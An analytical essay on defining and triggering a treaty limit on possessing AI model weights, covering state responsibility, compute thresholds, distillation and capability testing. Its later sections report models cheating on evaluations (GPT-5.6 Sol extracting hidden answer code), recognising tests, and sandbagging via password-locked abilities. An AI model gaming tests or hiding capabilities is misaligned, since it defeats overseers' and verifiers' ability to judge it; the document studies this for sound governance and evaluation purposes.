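Treaties bind states, but companies and individuals hold most AI models. Under the general law of state responsibility, a state is responsible for its own agencies and for private people acting on its instructions or under its direction or control, but not normally for everyone on its territory. A treaty can go further. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the OPCW carries out, requires each party to declare weapons that it owns or possesses and any in a place "under its jurisdiction or control" (OPCW, *Article III*). Ownership, possession, jurisdiction and control each cover different cases when applied to AI models.

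| Word in the Convention | Cases that it settles | Cases that it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Owns | A government's own copy in a foreign data centre | Stolen copies, and weights with no clear legal owner |
| Possesses | A stolen copy that a government agency holds | An encrypted file whose key is elsewhere, and a key split between two holders |
| Jurisdiction (over a place) | Copies held by companies, cloud hosts and private people on a state's territory | Copies that its companies keep abroad |
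| Control (over a place) | Copies at an overseas military base or in occupied territory | A rented server in another country that the state operates remotely |

In the Convention, "control" refers to the place, not the weapon. This works for shells, because whoever controls a warehouse controls the shells in it. But a government that logs in to a rented server abroad controls the model on it without controlling the building. The word "owns" covers this case if the government owns the weights, but if it stole them, only a broad reading of "possesses" does. An AI treaty should therefore refer to control over the weights as well as over places.

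A state can also control access to a building on another state's territory. Under a 2017 agreement, Estonia keeps copies of important government databases in a data centre in Luxembourg, with protections like those of an embassy. If Estonia put a frontier model there, Luxembourg's police could not simply go in and inspect it. For similar situations, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires a state to report weapons on its territory that another state owns, possesses and keeps in a place under that other state's jurisdiction or control. The same rule would suit AI models. Estonia would declare the model, Luxembourg would report what it knew about it, and the two accounts could be checked against each other.

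A test based on territory misses copies that a company holds abroad. The United States took a different approach in January 2025, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that placed a new control on the weights of advanced models. *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* describes the rule. The control applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. One exemption from the licence requirement depended on where a company or its ultimate parent had its headquarters, as *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* explains. Under that test, a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company would count as Chinese when it sought weights.

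The rule also covered some weights produced outside the United States. According to Faegre Drinker, another law firm, it included a warning to American cloud companies about training an advanced model for the US subsidiary of a foreign company and then handing over the weights. The framework also set security conditions for companies storing advanced models in countries that the government considered risky, as Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* describes. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the whole framework, days before most of it was due to apply, so we don't know how well the weights control would have worked. The control covered only the movement of weights, so an American company could keep as many copies at home as it liked.

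An AI treaty should probably hold both the state where a company's copy of a model is located and the state where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters responsible for that copy. Both states might then declare the same copy, but this does no harm if each declaration identifies the model and the site.

Private individuals need a different rule. Read literally, "any place under its jurisdiction" includes every laptop in the country, so a government would be in breach whenever someone there downloaded a prohibited model. A state cannot guarantee that no copies exist, but it can be expected to ban private possession, make reasonable efforts to enforce the ban, and act when it learns of a copy.

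### What the holder must know

The UK comes closest to a criminal ban on possessing an AI model. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* will criminalise making, possessing or supplying a "thing" made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. "Thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service, so it plainly covers a model's weights.

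As far as the public record shows, the offence is not yet in force. The Act became law on April 29, 2026, and some of its provisions took effect two months later, according to the law firm DWF, in *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). But under the commencement section of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, this offence starts on a date that a minister must set by regulation. In late August, the government's legislation website still marked it as "prospective" in the part headed *Sexual offences and offenders*.

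Its defences are a useful template. An accused person has a defence if they prove that they did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what the item was. Someone who received it without asking for it has a defence if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. An internet company that stores a user's file commits no offence if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly once it finds out. Intelligence officers and the communications regulator's staff may possess such tools for their official work, as may anyone acting to prevent or investigate crime. Company officers are guilty along with the company if they consented to the offence or connived in it.

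Parliament treated some harmful generators differently from others. A separate offence in the same Act, under the heading *Purported intimate image generators*, deals with making or supplying tools for fake intimate images, but its title does not mention possessing them.

The British child-abuse offence depends on what a tool was made or adapted for, so a general-purpose image model is not illegal simply because someone could misuse it. That test would not work for frontier models, which are general-purpose almost by definition. The same weights can write payroll software or look for weaknesses in a power grid, and the holder can switch between these uses from one request to the next. A possession limit has to apply whatever the holder intends, because one that depended on intent would let any government keep any model by describing its purpose as peaceful.

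Individuals and companies should count as possessing a model only if they know they have it. Knowledge also matters for states, because a rival could plant a covered model on a government server and then ask for an inspection. A fair rule would give a state a few days to report and delete an unexpected copy after discovering it. But a government should not be able to plead ignorance of a model that its own agencies deliberately acquired, even through a secret programme.

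### Six test cases

A definition for a treaty could then read as follows:

1. A person or state possesses a covered model if it can copy the weights in readable form, or run them without anyone else's continuing permission.
2. "Weights" includes compressed copies, derivative models, and any parts from which the holder, alone or acting with others, could assemble a working model.
3. Whoever stores weights without being able to read or run them is a custodian and must report them on learning what they are.
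4. A state answers for its agencies everywhere, for companies on its territory or with headquarters there, and for taking reasonable steps against private holdings.
5. Intent does not matter. A holder who did not know, and had no reason to suspect, has a short period in which to report and delete.

**An encrypted copy in a foreign cloud.** A ministry in one state stores an encrypted model with a company in another and keeps the key at home. The ministry possesses the model, and the company is a custodian. The chemical-weapons wording would also make the host state answerable, because the file is in a place under its jurisdiction, though nobody there can read it. The company may become a possessor if the ministry runs the model on the company's machines, because the chips have to work on decrypted weights, which an operator with enough access might copy. Some chips, including the H100, have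 features for hiding data from the machine's owner, so the company's status depends on how well those features work.

**A key split between two states.** Cryptographers can split the key to an encrypted model so that neither half reveals anything alone and the two together unlock it. Neither state can run the model alone, so it is unclear whether either "possesses" it in the ordinary sense. Under the words "acting with others", two allies who can combine their halves by telephone both possess the model. If the halves belong to the United States and China, both must still declare the model, because they could agree to unlock it. But either can keep it locked by refusing, so a treaty might accept this as a way of storing models that nobody wants to destroy.

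A paying user of an interface does not possess the model, even with unlimited requests and a private contract, as long as the company can end the service. A user who collects millions of answers and trains another model on them may breach a training rule or the company's terms, but still does not have the original model's weights.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model possesses it. Scher and colleagues put the training compute of two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A possession limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore put everyone who has either model in violation, while a limit of 10²⁵ would not. The 2025 US rule avoided this problem by exempting open-weight models. Copying that exemption into a treaty would create a loophole, because a state could steal a model, publish it anonymously and then keep it legally. A treaty exemption would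 need to cover only a list of models published before a fixed date.

A thief possesses a stolen model from the moment the copy is readable, and the victim still possesses the original. If the thief works for an intelligence agency, or for a contractor under its direction, the state is in breach. If the thief belongs to a criminal gang, the state where the gang operates has to act once it knows or should have known about the copy. A thief who took only an encrypted file, without the key, is a custodian under the definition, which seems too lenient for someone trying to decrypt it. A separate ban on unauthorised acquisition would cover this case.

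If the technical body in MIRI's draft asks for a copy of a model, inspectors who can load and test it possess it by any sensible definition, so the treaty needs an exemption for them. The British defence for official bodies covers acts done in the exercise of their functions. The treaty's exemption should be just as narrow, allowing the agency to hold the copy only for verification. A state should not be responsible for the copy merely because it hosts the agency's headquarters, or gain a right to use the model because its nationals work there. The agency could also keep the copy encrypted between tests and split the key with the state that supplied the model.

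## Training compute as the trigger for a possession limit

A possession limit needs a trigger, a measurable property that determines which models it covers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that most proposals for AI treaties use training compute. Training compute describes how a model was trained, so it suits a rule about training. It is less suited to a possession limit, which has to cover a model file that someone with no part in the training may hold years later.

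### Why training rules count operations

A rule of thumb for the number of operations in a training run is C ≈ 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. In mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token, N counts only the weights in use (the active weights). The 6 is the sum of about two operations per active weight to pass a token through the model (one multiplication and one addition) and about four to work out how to adjust the weights afterwards.

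A developer has to choose N and D before the run starts, so estimating C in advance takes one line of arithmetic. The developer can also estimate C by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the running time and the share of capacity the run uses. The EU's AI Act relies on such estimates, because it presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Companies must notify the regulator within two weeks of reaching the threshold and keep records of how they estimated the figure, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The duty to notify can apply while a company is still planning a run, because the company has to reserve the chips beforehand, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

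Heim and Koessler (2024) give the fullest defence of these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argue that, with a given training method, a developer cannot reduce compute without weakening the model, but it can train a model to do badly on a particular test. A cloud company can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or weights. Training cost also rises with compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that chip time costs about $7 million for a 10²⁵ FLOP run and about $70 million for a 10²⁶ FLOP run, so a high threshold does not affect small developers.

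Heim and Koessler defend training compute only as an "initial filter" for deciding which models deserve a closer look. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, which tends to make the model more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk. These relationships are loose, so Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". They would attach light, reversible duties to crude measures and keep burdensome ones for better measures. By that standard, training compute is a reasonable trigger for a duty to declare a model but a poor trigger for a duty to delete it.

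The computer scientist Hooker (2024) made the main case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calling existing ones "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She pointed out that small models were beating much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion weights, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion, and the best score of a small model on one public leaderboard roughly doubled in two years. She also argued that nobody had justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over any other number. A 2023 US executive order had set a special threshold of 10²³ for biology models, and at least one model had already exceeded it sixfold without clearly being more dangerous than its predecessors.

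Some of this evidence is about model size rather than training compute. Llama-3 8B is about 22 times smaller than Falcon 180B, but it was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with Falcon's 3.5 trillion, so by the formula it took only about five times less compute. That still supports Hooker's point, but less strongly.

Hooker wrote in 2024 that no deployed model had reached the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest training runs have probably passed it since, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects a median of 81 models above 10²⁶ FLOP and 165 above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. Regulators may soon be unable to examine every model above these thresholds.

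### What a file reveals about its training

Consider a file that holds a model with 49 billion active weights, and a possession limit of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives:

6 × (4.9 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

If the developer used 40 trillion tokens, it gives:

6 × (4.9 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Both token counts are hypothetical. Only the first model is legal to hold, with the dividing line at about 34 trillion tokens. But the two files would have the same size and layout. They would differ only in the values of their weights, which don't include a record of how many tokens the model was trained on.

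An inspector can count a model's weights. The number of active weights is usually in a small configuration file, and an inspector without that file could try different settings to see which works best. There is no similar way to find the number of training tokens. It can't be reliably inferred from the model's size either, because developers now go far beyond the ratio of tokens to weights that makes the best use of a given amount of compute. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated that ratio in 2022 at about 20 to 1, which would put the example model at about 1 trillion tokens and 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Developers exceed it because a small model with long training is cheaper to run. Llama-3 8B was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per weight and took almost twice the compute of BLOOM, an older open-weight model 22 times its size.

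Testing the model does not settle the question either. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their own models predicts that training the example model on 40 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion would lower its prediction error by only about 1 percent. Slightly better training data could easily have the same effect, and an inspector would not know what data the developer used.

The evidence is in the developer's records instead.

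| What the inspector needs to know | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|
| Total weights | The file |
| Active weights | The configuration file, or trial and error |
| Training tokens, including repeats | The developer's data and training logs |
| Chips used and for how long | The job logs of the developer or cloud company, and perhaps electricity bills |
| Later training by others | The records of each person who modified the model |
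| Compute spent generating training data | The logs of whichever model produced the data |

The two histories would be quite easy to distinguish using hardware logs. On ten thousand H100s running at 40 percent of capacity, the smaller run takes about 13 days and the larger about 34.

Someone who steals a model probably won't have its training logs, because running the model doesn't require them and a company has no reason to keep them on the servers that run the model for customers. A thief who did have the logs would be foolish to show them to an inspector, unless they put the model's training compute below the threshold. Logs are also easy to forge, so an inspector should want supporting evidence from a cloud company or from chip monitoring at the time of the training run.

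If an inspector can match a suspicious file to a stolen model by comparing their weights, the original developer's logs will supply the training compute. A treaty could therefore require developers to register the compute of each large model when they train it, so that an inspector would only have to identify the model. This would not work for a model that a government trained secretly before the treaty. Public figures are also incomplete. Scher and colleagues include a chart of notable models and their training compute, but only some of the estimates in it are confident because developers have not published enough data.

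A treaty could assume that unidentified files were trained on a large number of tokens. If it assumed 40 trillion, a 10²⁵ FLOP limit would cover any file with more than about 42 billion active weights unless the holder could prove that training took less compute than the limit. That would wrongly include some models, such as the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, which took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For a published model, the developer's figures could rebut the presumption. The rule would also make the number of active weights the trigger in practice, and developers can design models to keep that number down.

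EU regulators have faced a mild form of this problem. A company that modifies someone else's model may take on the developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Since the company may have no way to know or estimate that figure, EU guidelines supply fallback thresholds, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. These thresholds work because the company can measure its own training run, whereas someone who only holds a model file has no run to measure.

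### How a compute threshold ages

If better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of r each year, an ability that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training will take 10²⁴ FLOP after ln(100) ÷ ln(r) years.

| Yearly fall in the compute required | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP to become 10²⁴ |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years |
| 9 times | 2.1 years |
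| 60 times | 1.1 years |

Nobody knows which row is right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study's range of 2 to 6 times a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates ranging from 3 to 60 times a year.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) derives one such estimate by combining many tests into a single ability scale. In its fit, ability rises by 0.297 units a year at fixed compute, and by 0.168 units each time compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) at a fixed date. A year of progress therefore raises ability as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. Other reasonable fits give factors from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. For models with the best algorithms of their time, the central estimate is 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

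Algorithmic progress may not have a single yearly rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the measured gain came from the move to the transformer design, which nearly all language models now use, and from a better balance between model size and data. The gain also depends on scale. An earlier study had put a decade of progress at a factor of 22,000, but at 10¹⁶ FLOP it may be only about 20, less than the improvement in chips over the same period. This slightly eases the concern about very small training runs, but it is less reassuring at 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundred million times larger. The past rate may also not continue under a treaty that restricts research, as MIRI's draft does.

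As dangerous models come to need less compute, the usual remedy under a training limit is to lower the threshold. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators consider changing it at least every couple of months, and one of the treaties that Scholefield and colleagues review would have states meet at least once a year to consider this. A lower threshold affects only future training runs. This approach can work until people can train dangerous models on unmonitored chips. In the extreme case that *The Closing Window* describes, a single consumer graphics card would be enough, and limits based on compute would probably become infeasible.

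Lowering a possession threshold is much more disruptive than lowering a training threshold, because it outlaws some files that people already hold lawfully. It also covers the wrong files, since better algorithms make new models stronger at a given level of compute but don't change the weights in an old file. If a treaty lowered its limit from 10²⁵ to 10²³ FLOP over four years, everyone with a copy of Llama-3 8B would have to delete it, even though it would be no more dangerous than when they downloaded it.

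Leaving the threshold unchanged creates the opposite error. Suppose one developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024, another trains one with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, and training efficiency triples each year. Matching the newer model in 2024 would have taken about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A fixed limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore ban the older, weaker model and permit the newer one.

A threshold that depends on the training date avoids both errors. If the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP for models from 2026 and falls by a factor of three each year after that, the limit for a 2028 model is about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and older models keep their status. The inspector then needs a training date as well as a token count. A model gives some evidence of its age, since one that can describe the events of 2028 had some training after them, but a little recent post-training could make an old model look new. Somebody also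 has to choose how fast the limit falls, and over five years the difference between assuming threefold and sixfold yearly progress changes the limit by a factor of 32.

Hooker proposed a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover a fixed percentile of each year's models. If a possession rule used this threshold under a training cap, it would keep covering each year's top models, however weak, and would leave open how to treat stronger models trained before the cap.

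There are also reasons to let a threshold rise. Heim and Koessler point out that society may get better at defending itself against a given ability, and that regulators may find that models they once feared are harmless. They treat the pace of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast a threshold might need to fall.

### Ability that the count leaves out

Post-training can add far more ability than its compute suggests. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements are worth as much as multiplying the original training compute by 5 to 20, while fine-tuning usually takes about 1 percent of that compute. For the 49-billion-weight model trained on 15 trillion tokens, 1 percent more compute brings the total to about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under a 10²⁵ limit, but a fivefold gain would make it perform like a model trained with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

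Heim and Koessler would therefore count only the main training run and set the threshold lower, perhaps by a factor of ten, to leave room for later improvements. This suits a possession limit because the compute figure for the original run never changes. But their argument that post-training uses too little compute to matter has weakened. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, used about as much compute as the main run. The European Commission (2025) instead asks companies in its guidelines to count nearly everything that adds to a model's abilities before release. If a company privately generates 100 training examples and keeps the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100.

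Extra computation during inference makes a model more capable without changing the file. Suppose a model writes a working program on 10 percent of its attempts. With 20 independent attempts and an automatic way of checking them, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. Real attempts are rarely independent, and many tasks have no reliable check, so the gain is usually smaller. Letting a model reason for longer before it answers has a similar effect. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), none of the existing threshold laws attaches any duty to inference. How dangerous a file is therefore depends partly on how many chips its holder has, which a trigger based on past training cannot account for.

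Distillation has become the most contested of these routes. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on them, according to Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, a Romanian account of a Reuters investigation. If each example were 2,000 tokens long, one pass through them would take about 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly a millionth of the compute originally used to train Qwen2.5-72B.

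Companies now report distillation on a much larger scale. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The largest campaign switched to new versions of Claude within 24 hours of their release, according to DQ Channels' *Anthropic flags industrial scale distillation attacks*. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of holding 28.8 million conversations through 25,000 accounts. In July, White House adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3, an open-weight model that users found competitive with the best American ones (Formosa Deportiva's *From Silicon Valley to DC, the tech world is suddenly obsessed*).

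The accused side disputes the significance of distillation. According to Mediafax, Chinese officials told their American counterparts that it is an ordinary technique and that they would act on proven theft, and people in the Chinese industry also credit better algorithms and model designs for their progress. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other companies also called distillation "a widely used technique" in an open letter against hasty restrictions on open-weight models. Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* argues that the Alibaba campaign did not necessarily work, because recent models can detect such attempts and give deliberately unhelpful answers. The accusations come from companies with a commercial interest and from a government in a trade dispute. They are based on numbers of accounts and conversations, which show the scale of the effort but not how much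 ability passed to the other model.

Even on Anthropic's figures, the compute is small. If a teacher with 500 billion active weights produced 2,000 tokens for each of the 28.8 million conversations, generating the conversations and training the 49-billion-weight model on them would take about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP in total, less than 1 percent of a 10²⁵ FLOP limit.

Blocking accounts used to distill a model offers only limited protection. Martindale reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (September 2026) that direct attacks may be fairly simple to stop, but developers can also buy other people's conversations with a model, which is much harder to prevent. China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models. The European Commission does not ask companies to count the compute used to produce publicly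 available AI-generated text, since they may be unable to tell it from other public text.

EU law partly corrects for models that its compute threshold misclassifies. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a company whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP can argue, based on the model's capabilities, that it poses no systemic risk, and that the Commission can designate a model as risky on its own initiative. A treaty agency with the same two powers could exempt a harmless old model and add a dangerous distilled one by name. To add a model, though, the agency would first have to learn that it existed and then show what it could do, without being able to rely on its training compute for either.

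## Capability tests as the trigger for a possession limit

The main advantage of using capability tests as the trigger for a possession limit is that anyone with a model's weights can test it without needing its training logs. The tests work on a developer's own model, a stolen copy, a distilled model or a model that a ministry trained in secret.

Capability tests would work poorly as the trigger for a training limit, because there is no model to test before a training run. Developers can forecast a model's average prediction error fairly well, but not which particular abilities it will have. Scher and colleagues concede that "nobody knows what scale of training would reach particularly dangerous AI capability levels", which is one reason they set their training cap low. The campaign group PauseAI included abilities "expected to exceed GPT-4" in its proposed threshold, but according to Scholefield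 and colleagues, it also noted that abilities are hard to predict and that this part may be hard to enforce.

A possession limit triggered by capability tests does not require anyone to predict a model's capabilities before training, but it takes effect only after a dangerous model has been built and tested. A treaty would therefore have to let developers hold an untested model for some weeks, preferably in secure storage.

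### From a dangerous ability to a verdict

A tester chooses a dangerous ability and a set of tasks that stand in for it. Testers can rarely use the real task, since they can't let a model attack a working power grid or have volunteers grow a dangerous pathogen. The researcher Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, argues that such substitutes are better at showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability than that it has one. A model that can't answer questions about virology probably can't help a novice make a weapon, but a model that answers them all may still be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. Righetti would prefer tests that leave policymakers in no doubt, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon. A rule that can force a government to delete a model needs evidence about that strong, which is slow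 and expensive to gather.

The tester then needs a threshold for applying the limit. METR, a US non-profit that tests AI models, rates them by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long people take. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and times them. METR then fits a curve to a model's chance of success on tasks of different lengths, and the model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. A treaty could cover every model with a horizon above 24 hours, for example, but nobody has shown that models become dangerous at 24 hours rather than at 10 or 100. METR's tasks also come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so they would reveal little about whether a model could help someone build biological weapons.

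The third step is to decide what tools and resources the model gets. A model on its own only produces text. To operate a computer, it needs a harness, which is software that gives it tools, carries out its commands and returns the results. The tester also has to limit tokens and working time. For a possession limit, the tester should switch off all safeguards, because someone with the weights can remove them too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two versions of one model, Claude Fable 5.1 for the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted customers. They have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. Testing Fable 5.1 would show what the public can do with it, but someone who stole the weights could get the model to do anything Mythos 5.1 can.

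METR usually takes at least one or two weeks to score a new model. It first tries the model on a small practice set to find a harness that suits it, then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set, about a thousand runs in all. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, and METR checks that the model had enough tokens.

Finally, someone has to decide how to treat an uncertain result. Suppose the threshold is 50 percent and a model solves 45 of 100 tasks. If the tasks are a random sample of those that measure the ability, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 35 to 55 percent, so the model's true success rate could be above or below the threshold. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus two percentage points would take about 2,400 tasks. Running the same tasks again helps less, because a model often gets the same result each time. METR found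 that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

A treaty could give the holder the benefit of the doubt and cover a model only if its whole interval is above the line, or it could err on the side of caution and cover a model if any part of its interval is on or above the line. Miotti and his co-author Akash Wasil lean towards caution. They argue that developers should have to provide "affirmative evidence of safety", as Scholefield and colleagues report.

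### How much one score can vary

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games from ARC Prize, a US foundation. It shows how much a score can depend on the harness, the software that runs the model during a test, although it doesn't measure a dangerous ability. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported best scores for the model of 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The higher score cost about $19,000 to obtain, and the lower score about $26,000.

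Astra's score also depended on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With the Standard harness, it scored 35.2 percent with no reasoning, 17.5 percent at low effort and 62.7 percent at maximum effort. If a treaty fixed only the puzzles and the pass mark, whoever chose the test settings could determine whether a model passed.

ARC Prize considers both scores valid for different purposes. The Standard harness compares models from different companies on equal terms, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with tools its developer designed. A possession limit should use the second kind of test, because a holder will use the best tools available. Mixing the two can badly mislead people. The technology news site TNW reports in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that a widely repeated comparison put Astra's 99.9 percent beside 7.8 percent for OpenAI's earlier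 GPT-5.6 Sol, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same mistake in its coverage. Governments looking for grounds to accuse each other could easily repeat it.

METR had too few hard tasks when it tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. It estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. When METR added the result to its public chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

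METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating by exploiting bugs in the test environment more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of Sol's time horizon depends on how METR treats the runs in which it cheated.

The table applies two invented legal lines to these results, 80 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and a time horizon of 24 hours.

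| Model | Choice by the testers | Result (95 percent interval) | Best estimate against the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% | Below |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% | Above |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Count cheating as failure | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | Below |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Leave out the runs with cheating | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | Above |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Count cheating as success | Over 270 hours | Above |
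| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | Usual method | At least 16 hours (8.5 to 55) | Unclear |

METR did not consider any of Sol's three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond existing models. This approach is reasonable for a risk assessment, but a government accused of breaking a treaty would be unlikely to accept its result as proof.

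Tests are better at detecting large differences in capability than small ones. The Decoder reports that METR believes its tasks could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best public ones. A treaty could therefore set two capability thresholds instead of one. It would allow unrestricted possession of models clearly below the lower threshold and apply the full limit to models clearly above the upper one. Holders of models in between might only have to declare them and store them securely until a better test existed.

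The test itself also changes. In January 2026, METR (2026) added 73 tasks to its set, removed 15 and updated 53. In March it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. A treaty could fix one version of a test permanently, but then the tasks would leak and developers could train on them, deliberately or not. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI suspected that the model had already seen some of the material, so it built a new version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. A treaty's test would have to be secret and regularly renewed, so every party would have to trust the people who wrote it.

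### What a test can miss

A test can miss an attack that a model rarely completes, but one success can be enough to do harm. Suppose a model completes an attack on 2 percent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. A tester who makes 20 attempts has about a 67 percent chance of seeing no successes. A holder of the model, who has more time and probably more chips, could make 200 attempts and would have about a 98 percent chance of at least one success.

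Some models can also recognise a test and may behave differently because of it. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, is a more serious problem. Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging in Mythos 5.1, but the company also found the model unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

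Under a treaty that limits possession of capable models, a holder may want its model to fail the capability test. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained language models to hide an ability unless the request contained a password, so a tester without the password saw a weak model. Further training on a few good examples of the task often brought the ability back, so testers need permission to question the model and to train a copy of it. Righetti's view that failing a test is reassuring holds only if nobody has tampered with the model.

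A model can also pass a capability test and become dangerous later without any change to its weights. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes such a gain in capability for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already been released. The two settings let the model retain its reasoning and condense long conversations. Post-training can increase a model's capabilities further. A passing result should therefore expire, perhaps after a year, and the treaty should set the test's threshold somewhat below the level its members consider dangerous.

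Expiring test results create an unusual legal problem, because a ministry could break the treaty without changing its model if someone elsewhere published a better harness. The ministry would need time to secure or delete the model, starting when the agency announced the new result.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic apply their own thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic already use capability triggers to decide which safeguards a model needs. Anthropic calls these "if-then" commitments, meaning that if a model reaches a certain ability, the company takes certain precautions.

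OpenAI's policy has two upper levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it can develop working attacks on well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws, or can meaningfully help with stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. Neither condition for Critical contains a number, and OpenAI's staff have to decide how many systems are "many" and how well protected a system must be to count as "hardened".

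On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that was enough for it to pause internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. By September 1 it had more evidence. Besides the two ExploitBench results, experts had seen Astra find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combine them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. In a hardened operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control. OpenAI then concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. The expert tests match the wording of the threshold better than any benchmark score, but they are harder for outsiders to repeat.

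Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons, based partly on whom a model could help. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon with potentially catastrophic effects. CB-2 concerns new weapons that could cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches this level if it can replace the scarce specialists whom even a team with millions of dollars would otherwise have to recruit.

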